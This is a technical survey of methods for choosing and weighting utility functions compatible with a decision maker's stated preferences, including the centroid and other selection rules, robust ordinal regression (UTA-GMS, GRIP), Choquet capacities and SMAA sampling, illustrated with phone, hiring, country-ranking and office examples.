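The analytic centre coincides with the centroid here if the analyst lists only the four constraints that bound the set: the three stated preferences and the requirement that $a_1$ is worth at least 0. The usual method also requires $a_2$, $a_3$ and $a_4$ to be worth at least 0. These extra constraints exclude nothing, since all three are worth more than $a_1$, but each adds a slack to the product, which moves the centre to about (0.061, 0.167, 0.285, 0.487). This lowers the value of $\{a_4\}$ from 0.52 to 0.49, so it now ranks below $\{a_1, a_2, a_3\}$, whose value rises from 0.48 to 0.51.

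| Rule | Values of $a_1$ to $a_4$ | $\{a_1, a_4\}$ against $\{a_2, a_3\}$ | $\{a_4\}$ against $\{a_2, a_3\}$ | $\{a_4\}$ against $\{a_1, a_2, a_3\}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gap | 0, 0.167, 0.333, 0.5 | tie | tie | tie |
| Largest gap, with $a_1$ clear of zero | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | tie | loss | loss |
| Chebyshev centre | 0.07, 0.19, 0.31, 0.43 | tie | loss | loss |
| Analytic centre, all constraints listed | 0.061, 0.167, 0.285, 0.487 | win | win | loss |
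| Centroid | 0.063, 0.146, 0.271, 0.521 | win | win | win |

Every function in the table reproduces her three answers.

### Staying close to a plain average

Capacities have more free parameters than weighted sums, so the choice of rule matters even more for the Choquet integral. Marichal proposed an entropy for capacities that analysts can maximise, and Kojadinovic proposed minimising a variance. Both rules look at how much weight a criterion adds when it joins a group, $\mu(S \cup \{i\}) - \mu(S)$, and keep these contributions as equal as her answers allow. With n criteria, the variance is

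$$V(\mu) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i} \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!} \left( \mu(S \cup \{i\}) - \mu(S) - \frac{1}{n} \right)^2$$

The fraction with factorials is the weight that each group gets in the Shapley importance. The entropy has the same structure, with −p ln p in place of the squared term, where p is the contribution. If the decision maker has stated no preferences, both rules weight each group in proportion to its size, which makes the Choquet integral a plain average of the scores. The reasoning is that an analyst should treat criteria as alike and independent until the decision maker's answers show otherwise. Each rule has a single best solution, so the result doesn't depend on the solver.

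The review by Grabisch, Kojadinovic and Meyer (2008) covers the minimum-variance rule and a largest-gap rule for capacities. The two can give opposite predictions from the same answers. Suppose there are two criteria, and the decision maker prefers scores of (0.4, 0.4) to both (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the weight of each single criterion must be below 0.4. Minimum variance and maximum entropy set both weights just under 0.4, as close as possible to the 0.5 of a plain average. The largest-gap rule sets both to 0, which makes the utility of an alternative equal to its lowest score.

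An alternative with scores 0.2 and 0.8 gets almost 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.44 under minimum variance, which ranks it above (0.4, 0.4). Under the largest-gap rule it gets 0.2 and ranks below (0.4, 0.4). The first analyst would say she mildly dislikes imbalance and the second would say she cares only about the weakest score, though she gave both the same two answers.

An additive model shows the same contrast. The minimum-variance rule sets the values of the four phone features as close to 0.25 as her strict preferences allow. The side with more features then gets the higher utility in nine of the ten open pairs, and $\{a_1, a_4\}$ ties with $\{a_2, a_3\}$. Under the centroid rule, the side with the best unshared feature gets the higher utility in all ten. The two rules therefore agree on none of the pairs that her answers leave open, although each has a clear rationale.

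### Functions that represent the compatible set

Kadziński, Greco and Słowiński (2012), in *Selection of a representative value function in robust multiple criteria ranking*, start from the compatible set's predictions rather than from the shape of the set or its functions, as the earlier rules do. Their "representative value function" is meant to show clearly what the whole set implies. In a typical version, the analyst first finds the pairs on which all compatible functions agree (the necessary preferences) and maximizes the smallest utility difference among them. Holding that result fixed, the analyst then minimizes the differences for pairs on which compatible functions disagree. Large utility differences should then tend to mark well-supported preferences, and small ones doubtful preferences. The decision maker can choose among five such targets and set their order of priority.

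This makes the pick depend on which alternatives are on the list. Suppose the list contains the four phones with a single feature and the phone $\{a_2, a_3\}$. The first step gives the largest-gap values (0, 1/6, 1/3, 1/2), so $\{a_4\}$ ties with $\{a_2, a_3\}$. Now add a phone with none of the features. Every compatible function makes $\{a_1\}$ at least as good as this phone, so the rule has to separate them too. The values become (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4), and $\{a_4\}$ now ranks below $\{a_2, a_3\}$, even though the decision maker has given no new information and nobody would buy the added phone. This may be acceptable for displaying results on a fixed list, but it is awkward for a claim about what she prefers.

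Wójcik and colleagues choose a function using the shares of compatible functions that support each prediction. In their sorting problems, the analyst assigns alternatives to ordered classes such as poor, medium and good. One of their rules samples thousands of compatible functions, counts how often each alternative is assigned to each class, and picks the function whose assignments have the largest product of shares. They use a product because they think ratios matter. If 75% of functions put a city in one class and 25% put it in another, the first assignment has three times the support.

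An analyst who finds a single function too misleading can keep a small family of representative functions instead. A good family meets two conditions. If all compatible functions make one alternative at least as good as another, and some make it strictly better, every function in the family must make it strictly better. If compatible functions rank a pair in opposite orders, the family must include a function for each order. In the phone example, two functions are enough. The functions with values (1, 2, 4, 8) and (3, 5, 6, 7) give the same order for all 110 pairs that her answers and the model's assumptions settle, and opposite orders for all ten open pairs. She can compare the two lists of scores to see which pairs remain open. However, the family doesn't give her a complete ranking, which was the main reason for picking one function.

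### Tests on simulated decision makers

Researchers usually compare selection rules by inventing a decision maker. They choose a utility function, derive some answers from it, use each rule to fit a new function to those answers, and count how often each fitted function predicts the decision maker's remaining preferences.

Beuthe and Scannella did this with 353 road projects planned in Belgium, each scored from 1 to 5 on six criteria. In place of a decision maker, they used a linear function built by the Belgian road research centre to rank 25 reference projects, which they had designed so that scores on different criteria were uncorrelated. Even with these projects, the ranking allowed the second criterion any weight between 0.09 and 0.28, when its true weight was 0.20. The researchers compared each method's ranking of all 353 projects with the true function's ranking, using Kendall's coefficient,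 which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Averaging extreme solutions scored 0.911, the largest gap 0.872, and UTAMP2 0.965. When they replaced the straight lines in the true function with concave curves, the methods scored 0.899, 0.868 and 0.930 respectively, so UTAMP2 still came first and the largest gap last.

UTAMP2 had an advantage in this test because it favours straight lines and similar weights, and the road centre's function had both, with weights between 0.10 and 0.25. The test also used only two invented decision makers, and one's function was a bent version of the other's.

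Wójcik and colleagues ran a much larger test, comparing 16 rules on 19,200 sorting problems with two to five classes, three to nine criteria, and curves of one to five straight segments. In each problem, a randomly generated function and a set of thresholds between classes determined the correct class of each alternative. The researchers gave each rule three to ten examples per class and used it to sort ten more alternatives per class. The table gives the percentage of alternatives that some of the rules sorted correctly.

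| Rule | All problems | 3 examples per class | 10 examples per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analytic centre | 83.1 | 77.1 | 87.9 |
| Centroid | 81.3 | 74.6 | 86.7 |
| Most common assignments | 81.2 | 74.4 | 86.7 |
| Chebyshev centre | 81.0 | 74.2 | 86.4 |
| Largest gap (UTAMP1 for sorting) | 79.0 | 70.7 | 85.5 |
| UTAMP2 for sorting | 77.6 | 69.5 | 84.1 |
| Averaged extremes | 77.0 | 67.0 | 85.0 |
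| Representative function, two steps | 72.9 | 64.0 | 80.9 |
| Lowest total utility | 67.5 | 58.6 | 75.5 |

The centres did best, and their lead was largest when examples were scarce, which is when an analyst most needs a rule. UTAMP2 did worse than the largest-gap rule, so its success on the road projects did not extend to random functions. Averaging extremes worked well for straight-line functions (85.0%) but dropped to 70.3% for curves with five segments, while the analytic centre fell less, from 87.0% to 80.6%. Averaging extremes controls only the values at the ends of the curves, and the values in between depend on the solver.

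The representative function did poorly, although it uses information about the whole compatible set. Wójcik and colleagues attribute this to the compatible functions often sharing too few predictions to guide the choice. The result counts against using such a function alone as a predictor, but less against showing it to a decision maker to explain other results, a use the experiment did not test.

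A worked example with 30 European cities shows how different the functions behind these percentages can be. An invented decision maker sorted nine cities into three classes by their scores on four environmental criteria. The functions picked by all 16 rules reproduced those nine assignments. The function picked by maximising total utility gave almost all the value to scoring at least 5 out of 10 on water management and practically ignored the other three criteria, yet it sorted 16 of the remaining 21 cities correctly. Fair accuracy on new cases is therefore weak evidence that a function describes how someone thinks.

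About 94% of 10,000 sampled compatible functions put Paris in the top class, but the invented decision maker put it in the middle one. The centroid, the analytic centre and the rule based on the most common assignments all misclassified it. A central function reflects what most compatible functions predict, but a particular person's function may predict something else.

In the large experiment, the rule based on the most common assignments chose classes supported by 90% of compatible functions on average, but only 81% of its assignments were correct. If the invented functions and thresholds had been spread evenly over the compatible sets, these two figures should have been about equal. The analytic centre's assignments had less support (84%) but were correct more often. This suggests that the invented decision makers were concentrated in certain parts of the compatible sets, and that the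 analytic centre happened to match them better. A different way of generating decision makers could favour a different rule.

For rankings, the differences between good rules seem to be small. *Deriving rankings from incomplete preference information* (Vetschera, 2014) simulated decision makers who had additive utilities with unknown weights, up to 15 alternatives and up to seven criteria. Using the centroid instead of a largest-gap solution raised the correlation with the true ranking by only about 0.01. In the same regression, shrinking the compatible set from its full size to almost nothing was associated with a rise of about 0.35. The journal version, Vetschera (2017), also reports small but statistically significant differences between rules. Similarly, in Wójcik and colleagues' table, going from three examples per class to ten improved the centroid's results by 12 points, while the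 four best rules were within about two points of one another.

However, Vetschera found that additional true information often made the predicted ranking worse. Suppose, for example, that a woman choosing an office gives light a weight of 0.45 and location the rest, and her answers so far show only that the weight of light is below 0.8. The analyst uses the middle of the range, 0.4, and correctly predicts that she prefers an office with perfect location and no light to one with perfect light and a terrible location. She then truthfully gives an answer that implies a weight above 0.3. The middle moves to 0.55, and the analyst now wrongly predicts that she prefers the office with perfect light. Her answer ruled out false weights at the bottom of the range, which had been offsetting false weights at the top.

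More recent work has added little evidence on which rule to prefer. Wójcik (2024), in *Experimental analysis of the properties of models and decision support methods*, concludes that methods using random samples of compatible functions give the most robust recommendations. In the 2022 experiment, though, robustness meant agreement with other compatible functions, and the most accurate rule was not the most robust. Wójcik also complains that researchers who propose new procedures usually show only an application and don't compare the procedures with existing ones. The experiments described here tested the rules only on predicting the output of a formula, so they don't show how well any rule predicts the later choices of real people.

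### Is a reproducible pick an informed one?

A critic can accept all the benefits of a rule and still object that it adds no information about the decision maker. Two analysts who both use the centroid will get the same function, but their agreement is not evidence about her. The rules are all reproducible, yet they give conflicting answers on all ten open pairs. On this view, the analyst has only moved the arbitrary choice from the function to the rule. Wójcik and colleagues partly concede the point, calling the selection arbitrary and the problem of choosing the best model ill-defined.

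Defenders can reply that every generalisation from a few cases needs some preference among the hypotheses that fit them. *Selection of a representative decision recommendation using a set of value functions* calls this an "inductive preference" and builds on it to choose among whole rankings instead of single functions. The reply applies even to analysts who refuse to pick a function. If they assert only what all additive functions agree on, they have already excluded every non-additive function. In the phone example, 104 of the 110 supported pairs depend on the assumption that utility is additive with positive values.

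But needing some inductive preference doesn't justify any particular one. The analyst still needs a reason to think that it suits this person, which is easier to find for some assumptions than for others. The person can check additivity herself, for example by considering whether a headphone socket matters less to her on a phone with good speakers. The objective "maximise the product of the slacks" isn't stated in terms of her preferences, so the analyst must first work out what it implies about them.

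The analyst can often work this out. In the phone example, the centroid implies that $a_4$ exceeds $a_3$ by twice as much as $a_3$ exceeds $a_2$, whereas the largest-gap rule implies that the two differences are equal. If the decision maker agrees with either claim, her own judgement supports that pick. If she rejects both, the analyst learns something about her preferences that no rule could have supplied.

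Evidence about similar people could also inform the choice of rule. Reports cited by Segal-Halevi and colleagues suggest that doctors seeking internships care most about getting one of their top choices. If so, an analyst advising them has a reason to prefer the centroid, whose gaps widen towards the top of the ranking, over a rule that spaces values evenly. An analyst advising people who mainly want to avoid the worst options would have a reason to reject the centroid.

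## Asserting only what all compatible functions agree on

An analyst with no good reason to prefer one compatible function over another can choose to report only the preferences that all of them share. Greco and colleagues built a ranking method on this policy, called UTA-GMS, which was the first of a family of methods known as robust ordinal regression. "Ordinal regression" means fitting a utility function to stated preferences, and "robust" means that the conclusions hold whichever compatible function is the right one.

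The idea predates its name, since Kirkwood and Sarin published a way to rank alternatives with partial information in 1985. Gilbert and colleagues base their cautious predictions on a relation they call ordinal dominance, which they take from Fishburn and LaValle (1996). One alternative dominates another if it has the higher utility for all values of the unknown parameters that fit the decision maker's answers. Greco and colleagues criticized most earlier methods for relying on limits that people set on weights and for allowing only linear or piecewise linear curves. UTA-GMS instead uses people's comparisons of whole alternatives and allows any curve that never falls.

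### Necessary and possible preference

UTA-GMS produces two relations. An alternative x is necessarily at least as good as y, written $x \succsim^N y$, if U(x) ≥ U(y) for every compatible function U. It is possibly at least as good as y, written $x \succsim^P y$, if U(x) ≥ U(y) for at least one compatible function. For the decision maker who ranked four phone features from $a_4$ down to $a_1$, the phone $\{a_2, a_4\}$ is necessarily at least as good as $\{a_1, a_3\}$. The phones $\{a_1, a_4\}$ and $\{a_2, a_3\}$ are each possibly at least as good as the other, but neither is necessarily at least as good.

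The analyst tests a pair with the smallest and largest differences in utility, d(x, y) and D(x, y), computed under these constraints, where ε is the small margin for strict preference:

$$\begin{aligned}
&U(c) \ge U(d) + \varepsilon \ \text{ for every stated } c \succ d\\
&U(c) = U(d) \ \text{ for every stated } c \sim d\\
&u_i(\text{better level}) \ge u_i(\text{worse level}) \ \text{ on every attribute } i\\
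&u_i(\text{worst level}) = 0 \ \text{ on every attribute } i, \quad \textstyle\sum_i u_i(\text{best level}) = 1
\end{aligned}$$

Then $x \succsim^N y$ if $d(x, y) \geq 0$, and $x \succsim^P y$ if $D(x, y) \geq 0$. The shape of a curve between the levels that occur in these constraints makes no difference, so the analyst doesn't have to choose breakpoints.

A large margin ε makes the constraints exclude functions that do fit. Without any margin, the test for possible preference can give the wrong answer. The decision maker said that she prefers $\{a_4\}$ to $\{a_3\}$, so $\{a_3\}$ always has the lower utility, but the difference can be arbitrarily close to zero. A solver that ignores the margin will report that the largest value of $U(\{a_3\}) - U(\{a_4\})$ is exactly zero, and the analyst will wrongly conclude that $\{a_3\}$ is possibly at least as good. Figueira, Greco and Słowiński (2007),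 in *Building a Set of Additive Value Functions Representing a Reference Preorder*, avoid both errors by treating ε as another unknown. To test whether x is possibly at least as good as y, the analyst adds U(x) ≥ U(y) to the constraints and maximizes ε. The preference is possible only if ε can be positive.

The necessary relation is transitive, because if every compatible function puts x at least as high as y and y at least as high as z, then every one puts x at least as high as z. But it is usually incomplete, because compatible functions rank some pairs in opposite orders. The possible relation is complete, since any one compatible function ranks every pair, but it need not be transitive. For example, $\{a_3\}$ is possibly at least as good as $\{a_1, a_2\}$, which is possibly at least as good as $\{a_4\}$, but these two comparisons hold only under different functions, and no compatible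 function puts $\{a_3\}$ at least as high as $\{a_4\}$.

Before the decision maker has answered anything, the necessary relation is dominance, meaning that x is necessarily at least as good as y only if it is at least as good on every attribute. If y were better on one attribute, some function would assign all the value to that difference and rank y higher. Each answer only removes functions from the compatible set. The remaining functions still agree on everything that all the functions agreed on before, so the necessary relation can only grow and the possible relation can only shrink. Each answer adds at least the pair it concerns to the necessary relation, unless dominance or earlier answers already implied that pair.

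This guarantee no longer holds if the decision maker withdraws an answer or the analyst moves to a richer model, as cautious learning methods sometimes do. The necessary relation can then shrink. If her answers contradict one another, no function is compatible, and "every compatible function agrees" becomes trivially true of every pair. Greco and colleagues then look for the fewest answers to drop so that some function fits the rest. They give each answer a variable that is 0 if the answer is kept and 1 if it is dropped, and minimise the sum. If several sets of answers tie for the smallest, the decision maker chooses among them.

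### A hiring decision

Greco and colleagues illustrate UTA-GMS with an invented company whose chief executive wants to hire an international sales manager. A recruitment agency has given each candidate marks from 0 to 100 on three criteria. The paper lists 15 candidates, including these nine:

| Candidate | Sales management experience | International experience | Human qualities |
|---|---|---|---|
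| Ferret | 35 | 62 | 25 |
| Frechet | 9 | 62 | 88 |
| Martin | 0 | 24 | 73 |
| Fourny | 25 | 30 | 12 |
| Fleichman | 7 | 55 | 12 |
| Bassama | 28 | 18 | 28 |
| Calvet | 26 | 40 | 44 |
| Petron | 6 | 15 | 100 |
| Varlot | 62 | 43 | 0 |

Fifteen candidates make 105 pairs, and dominance settles 23 of them. The executive, who has sat in on four interviews, considers Ferret and Frechet equally good, Fourny worse than both, and Fleichman worse still. These judgments raise the number of settled pairs to 34. For example, Frechet dominates Martin and Ferret is as good as Frechet, so Ferret is necessarily at least as good as Martin.

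The executive then adds Martin and another candidate, El Mrabat, to his ranking, though he has interviewed neither. According to the paper, no additive function fits the longer ranking, so he removes El Mrabat. The example shows how the procedure is meant to work, but the printed marks don't produce this conflict. One additive function with rising curves gives Ferret and Frechet 0.5 each, Martin 0.4, Fourny 0.15, El Mrabat 0.1 and Fleichman 0, which is the order he stated.

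Once the executive places Martin between Frechet and Fourny, the necessary relation covers 38 pairs. One of the four new pairs is Petron over Psorgos, two candidates he has not compared with anyone. By preferring Martin to Fourny, he implied that raising human qualities from 12 to 73 is worth more than raising sales experience from 0 to 25. Petron leads Psorgos by 100 to 0 on human qualities and trails by only 6 to 16 on sales experience.

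The executive is less sure about Martin, so the method keeps two nested relations, one based only on his confident answers and one based on all of them. He can then see that ranking Ferret over Martin is based on his interviews, while ranking Petron over Psorgos depends on a guess about Martin.

### Statements about strength of preference

Figueira and colleagues extended UTA-GMS to a method called GRIP (Generalized Regression with Intensities of Preference). It accepts statements such as "I prefer x to y at least as much as I prefer w to z", either about whole alternatives or about levels of one attribute. In the first case, the constraint is

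$$U(x) - U(y) \ge U(w) - U(z)$$

This is linear, so the same programs apply. GRIP also reports which statements of this kind hold under all compatible functions and which hold under at least one. The decision maker doesn't have to compare every pair. Figueira and colleagues count this as an advantage over two older methods, AHP and MACBETH, which require complete sets of comparisons.

Such a statement can carry the same information as an ordinary comparison. Suppose the phone buyer says that she prefers $\{a_4\}$ to $\{a_3\}$ at least as much as $\{a_2\}$ to $\{a_1\}$. This implies that she likes $\{a_1, a_4\}$ at least as much as $\{a_2, a_3\}$, so she has ranked the two phones without having to picture either. She could equally well have compared them directly.

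A statement about a single attribute can provide more information than a single comparison of two alternatives. An office seeker might say that going from 200 to 300 square metres matters to her at least as much as going from 300 to 400. No single comparison of two offices can establish this, because each office has only one floor area. The analyst would need at least two comparisons involving another attribute. For instance, one could show that the first increase outweighs ten minutes of commuting, and the other that ten minutes of commuting outweigh the second increase.

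### Keeping every compatible capacity

The same approach works when criteria interact. *Robust stochastic sorting with interacting criteria hierarchically structured* (2020) credits the extension to a 2010 paper by Angilella, Greco and Matarazzo, who called it non-additive robust ordinal regression. The analyst replaces additive functions with Choquet integrals and keeps every capacity that reproduces the answers. One alternative is necessarily at least as good as another if its Choquet integral is at least as large under all these capacities.

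For the decision maker who prefers scores of (0.4, 0.4) to both (0, 1) and (1, 0), an alternative with scores (0.2, 0.8) is worth between 0.2 and 0.44. An alternative scoring 0.44 or more on both criteria is therefore necessarily at least as good, and one scoring 0.2 or less on both is necessarily no better. Between those limits, the ranking depends on the capacity. The minimum-variance and largest-gap rules ranked (0.4, 0.4) differently because it lies in this range.

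The decision maker can also make statements about the criteria themselves. Angilella, Catalfo and colleagues (2018), in *Robust sustainable development assessment with composite indices aggregating interacting dimensions*, apply the method to 51 municipalities near Catania in Sicily, scored on ten indicators. Their hypothetical policy maker says, for example, that social sustainability is more important than environmental sustainability, and that two of the environmental indicators reinforce each other. The analyst turns these statements into linear constraints on the Shapley importance and the interaction index. This assumes that the policy maker uses "important" to mean what the Shapley formula measures.

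Widening the class of functions can shrink the necessary relation but never enlarge it. Every weighted sum is also a Choquet integral, so a preference that holds under all compatible Choquet integrals also holds under all compatible weighted sums, but the converse can fail.

### Best and worst ranks

The two relations compare alternatives in pairs, so they can leave out information about the ranking as a whole. Suppose three offices have scores for light and location of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6), and nothing is known about the weights in a weighted sum. No office is necessarily at least as good as another. But the third office can never come last, because the first beats it only if light has a weight above 0.6, the second beats it only if light has a weight below 0.4, and both cannot be true at once.

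Analysts can recover this information by computing the best and worst rank that each alternative reaches under any compatible function. Kadziński, Corrente and colleagues (2014), in *Preferential reducts and constructs in robust multiple criteria ranking and sorting*, set out the programs. For the best rank of alternative a, the program is

$$\min \sum_{b \ne a} v_b \quad \text{such that} \quad U(a) + M v_b \ge U(b) \ \text{ for every other } b, \quad v_b \in \{0, 1\}$$

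where U again ranges over the compatible functions. M is a number large enough to cancel the constraint when $v_b$ is 1, so the sum counts the alternatives that must rank above a. The best rank is that count plus one. A similar program finds the worst rank by counting the alternatives that must rank below a. If no two alternatives tie, a can also reach every rank in between.

Kadziński and colleagues apply this to 24 countries in Asia and Australasia that the Economist Intelligence Unit had scored on five aspects of democracy. They assume each curve is a straight line, so the model is a weighted sum with four free weights. Without any answers, each country has 9.1 possible ranks on average. Five invented answers, such as "the Philippines over Mongolia", reduce this to 4.0. The Philippines scores above 9 out of 10 on elections and on civil liberties but below 4 on political culture, so its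 rank depends heavily on the weights. The answers narrow its possible ranks from 5th through 23rd to 5th through 8th.

### Is the necessary relation too sparse to use?

A method that asserts only what is certain may assert too little to support a decision. In the hiring example, 67 of the 105 pairs remain undecided after the executive has ranked five candidates. Worse, the method hasn't narrowed the choice of whom to hire. Dominance alone leaves six people who could be the best: Ferret, Frechet, Bassama, Calvet, Petron and Varlot. After the executive's answers, each of the six still comes first under some compatible function, with Ferret and Frechet sharing first place. Spliet and Tervonen's doubts about comparing whole alternatives concerned the same kind of model, in which the curves can take any rising shape.

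Under a stricter model, in which the executive's utility function is a weighted sum of the marks, his first four-candidate ranking settles 84 pairs instead of 34, and adding Martin raises this to 102. Varlot comes first under every compatible set of weights, although the executive has never compared him with anyone and the agency gave him 0 for human qualities. Few people would accept that conclusion based on opinions about Ferret, Frechet, Fourny and Fleichman. The conclusion depends on the assumption that a point of sales experience is worth as much between 35 and 62 as between 9 and 35, which the executive never endorsed.

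The encouraging results for the 24 countries depend on the same straight-line assumption, as does a second test in which Kadziński and colleagues sort the countries into four types of regime. Eight example assignments determine the class of 17 countries, including the eight used as examples. Six others could belong to either of two classes, and Malaysia could belong to any of three. A necessary relation is therefore sparse partly because the model is flexible, and the extra conclusions in a fuller relation may come from a stricter model.

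Defenders of robust ordinal regression reply that an undecided pair is useful information. The executive learns that he has no grounds yet for passing over Bassama, Calvet, Petron or Varlot. With a single fitted function, he would have seen someone ranked first and would not have learned this.

He can also use the undecided pairs to choose what to compare next. Three of the five people he ranked (Martin, Fourny and Fleichman) were already ruled out because someone else dominated them. If he now preferred Ferret to each of the four unranked contenders, those four answers would establish that nobody is better than Ferret or Frechet. Greco and colleagues designed UTA-GMS for this kind of dialogue, in which the decision maker sees the current relation and then adds to it or objects to part of it.

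The analyst can also explain each conclusion by naming the answers that produced it. Kadziński and colleagues look for a smallest sufficient set of answers, meaning one from which no answer can be removed without losing the conclusion. One way to find such a set is to drop the answers one at a time and restore any that the conclusion turns out to need. A conclusion may have several of these sets. For example, Papua New Guinea necessarily ranks at least as high as Malaysia for either of two reasons:

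- the decision maker put Fiji over Thailand and the Philippines over Mongolia; or
- she put Japan over South Korea, the Philippines over Mongolia, and Kyrgyzstan over Kazakhstan.

Both sets include her preference for the Philippines over Mongolia, so the conclusion would no longer follow if she withdrew that answer. If she finds the conclusion absurd, she knows to reconsider that answer first. The same technique can explain why her answers rule out a preference. For example, Singapore can't rank as high as the Philippines, but it could if she dropped either the answer about Mongolia or the one about Kazakhstan.

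These replies work well when the decision maker has time for more questions, but less well when she must decide immediately. The executive would have a shortlist of six and no advice on choosing from it, unless the analyst also showed him a representative function. As Angilella and colleagues point out, the two relations also don't show how many compatible capacities favour each side, so a pair on which 99% of the functions agree looks the same as one on which they split evenly.

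### Unknown preferences and missing ones

A pair of alternatives can stay undecided because the analyst doesn't know the decision maker's preference, or because the decision maker doesn't have one. Robust ordinal regression fits the first case most naturally. In that case, one of the compatible functions represents the decision maker's preferences, and the necessary and possible relations converge on its ranking as she answers more questions.

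Economists have also developed a theory for the second case. In *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2004), Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok studied preferences between lotteries. They kept the usual axioms except the one requiring a person to be able to compare any two options. They proved that such preferences have an expected multi-utility representation, which means that there is a set $\mathcal{U}$ of utility functions such that

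$$p \succsim q \quad \text{exactly when} \quad E_p[u] \ge E_q[u] \ \text{ for every } u \in \mathcal{U}$$

where $E_p[u]$ is the expected utility of lottery p. This has the same form as the definition of necessary preference, but the set means something different. It describes the person's own preferences, not an analyst's ignorance of them. No single function in it is her true one, so further questions would not reveal which to use. Picking the centroid or any other single member would credit her with preferences she doesn't have.

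Giarlotta and Greco (2013) studied pairs of necessary and possible relations without assuming utility functions at all. As Angilella and colleagues summarise the theory, such a pair must satisfy four conditions:

- The necessary relation is transitive, and every alternative is at least as good as itself.
- Every necessary preference is also possible.
- A necessary preference followed by a possible one, or the reverse, gives a possible one.
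- For any x and y, either x is necessarily at least as good as y, or y is possibly at least as good as x.

These conditions hold exactly when some family of complete rankings generates the pair. A preference is necessary if it appears in every ranking in the family and possible if it appears in at least one. The family can be interpreted as either the rankings an analyst has not yet ruled out or the rankings a person finds reasonable from different points of view.

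Greco and Słowiński (2024), in *Representation of preferences for multiple criteria decision aiding*, distinguish contradictory comparisons from unknown ones when someone's points of view are known. In their example, a dean compares two students. The first has marks of 80 in mathematics, 90 in physics, 50 in literature and 70 in philosophy, and the second has 70, 80, 80 and 70. From a point of view that weights all subjects equally, the second student leads by 75 to 72.5. From one that counts the sciences four times as much as the humanities, the first leads by 80 to 75. Greco and Słowiński call this comparison contradictory because both results hold when each weight changes by up to 15%, so refining the weights within that range will not resolve the disagreement. They call a comparison unknown when small changes in the weights reverse the order within every point of view.

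An analyst can look for signs of a missing preference by asking about an undecided pair more than once. A person who has a preference should usually give the same answer each time, while someone who has none may hesitate or change her answer. She may also stay undecided when one option improves slightly. If she were indifferent between two offices, a small cut in the rent of one should make her prefer it.

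Forcing a person to choose between options she can't compare can do harm. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that she will look irrational to an AI system that learns her utility function from her choices, because she may choose at random and later reverse her choice.

A forced answer also affects other pairs. Suppose the phone buyer has no preference between $\{a_4\}$ and $\{a_2, a_3\}$, but the analyst insists on an answer and she says $\{a_4\}$. Then $a_4$ must be worth at least as much as $a_2$ and $a_3$ together, which settles seven of the ten open pairs. If she had said $\{a_2, a_3\}$ instead, her answer would have settled three. Either way, the analyst would report several necessary preferences that depend on an arbitrary answer.

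UTA-GMS doesn't require a complete ranking of the reference alternatives, so the decision maker can decline to compare a pair. But it treats a pair she couldn't compare exactly like a pair nobody asked her about. Her refusal implies that the set of functions describing her preferences contains some that rank the pair in opposite orders. The linear programs can't impose this condition because it applies to the set as a whole, and they can only constrain one function at a time.

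## Weighting the compatible functions

The compatible functions may nearly all agree on one undecided pair and split evenly on another. The phone buyer from earlier ranked four features from $a_4$ down to $a_1$. If the utilities are scaled so that the four values are at least 0 and add up to 1, 93% of the compatible set by volume puts $\{a_4\}$ above $\{a_1, a_2\}$, while only 50% puts $\{a_4\}$ above $\{a_1, a_2, a_3\}$. Robust ordinal regression reports both pairs as undecided.

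For a decision maker who has to choose today, it matters whether a comparison holds in 99% of the compatible functions or only 51%. If each function is equally likely to be hers, acting on the comparison would be wrong 1% of the time in the first case and 49% in the second. Weighting keeps all the functions and shows how much weight supports each side of the comparison, but somebody has to supply the weights.

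### From volumes to acceptability

In *Multiple‐attribute decision making with partial information*, Charnetski and Soland (1978) proposed an early version of this approach for weighted sums. The decision maker's partial information about the weights defines a polyhedron of feasible weights. Their "comparative hypervolume criterion" compares alternatives by the volume of the part of the polyhedron where each is best. They estimated these volumes by random sampling.

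In a companion paper, Charnetski and Soland (1979) gave every feasible set of weights "the same chance" of being the right one and compared alternatives by their expected utility. This amounts to using the weights at the polyhedron's centre of mass. Expected utility and volume can rank alternatives differently, because volume doesn't measure how much better one side is under each function. For example, $\{a_4\}$ and $\{a_1, a_2, a_3\}$ each have the higher utility in half of the compatible set, but their average utilities are 0.52 and 0.48.

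The best-known method of this kind is stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA), which Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen (1998) introduced for groups of decision makers. It finds which weights would make each alternative the best, without requiring the decision makers to state any preferences. *SMAA-2* (Lahdelma and Salminen, 2001) extended the analysis from first place to every rank.

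The extension matters for compromises, such as the third office in the earlier example, where the three offices' scores for light and location are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6). The table gives the share of weights that ranks each office first, second and third, assuming that the weight of light is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

| Office | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
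| (1, 0) | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| (0, 1) | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| (0.6, 0.6) | 20% | 80% | 0% |

The balanced office comes first least often, but it has the best expected rank (1.8 against 2.1) and beats each of the others for 60% of the weights. According to *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026), expected rank is one of two common ways to turn such shares into a single ranking.

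SMAA also computes a "central weight vector" for each alternative, which is the average of the weights that rank it first. For the office with perfect light, this vector gives light a weight of 0.8. An analyst can therefore tell the decision maker what preferences would typically lead someone to choose that office, and she can judge whether she shares them.

### Sampling from a polyhedron

Exact volumes are hard to compute when there are many unknowns, so analysts estimate them by drawing random functions from the compatible set and counting how many give each result. A simple way to do this is to draw values at random and discard those that contradict the decision maker's answers. On average, this keeps one draw in 24 when four features are ranked and one in 3,628,800 when ten are. Sorting the values avoids discarding draws when the answers are a plain ranking of features, but not when they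 concern whole alternatives.

Hit-and-run sampling avoids the waste. It starts from any compatible function and picks a random direction. The line through the starting function in that direction crosses the polyhedron in a segment, and the next function is a random point on that segment. It then repeats these steps from the new point.

Suppose the current values of $a_1$ to $a_4$ are (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4) and the chosen direction moves value from $a_1$ to $a_4$. The method can move up to 0.1 before $a_1$ reaches zero. It can also move up to 0.1 in the opposite direction, until $a_1$ equals $a_2$ and $a_4$ equals $a_3$. The next function therefore lies between (0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3). Consecutive draws are similar, but over a long run they cover the polyhedron evenly.

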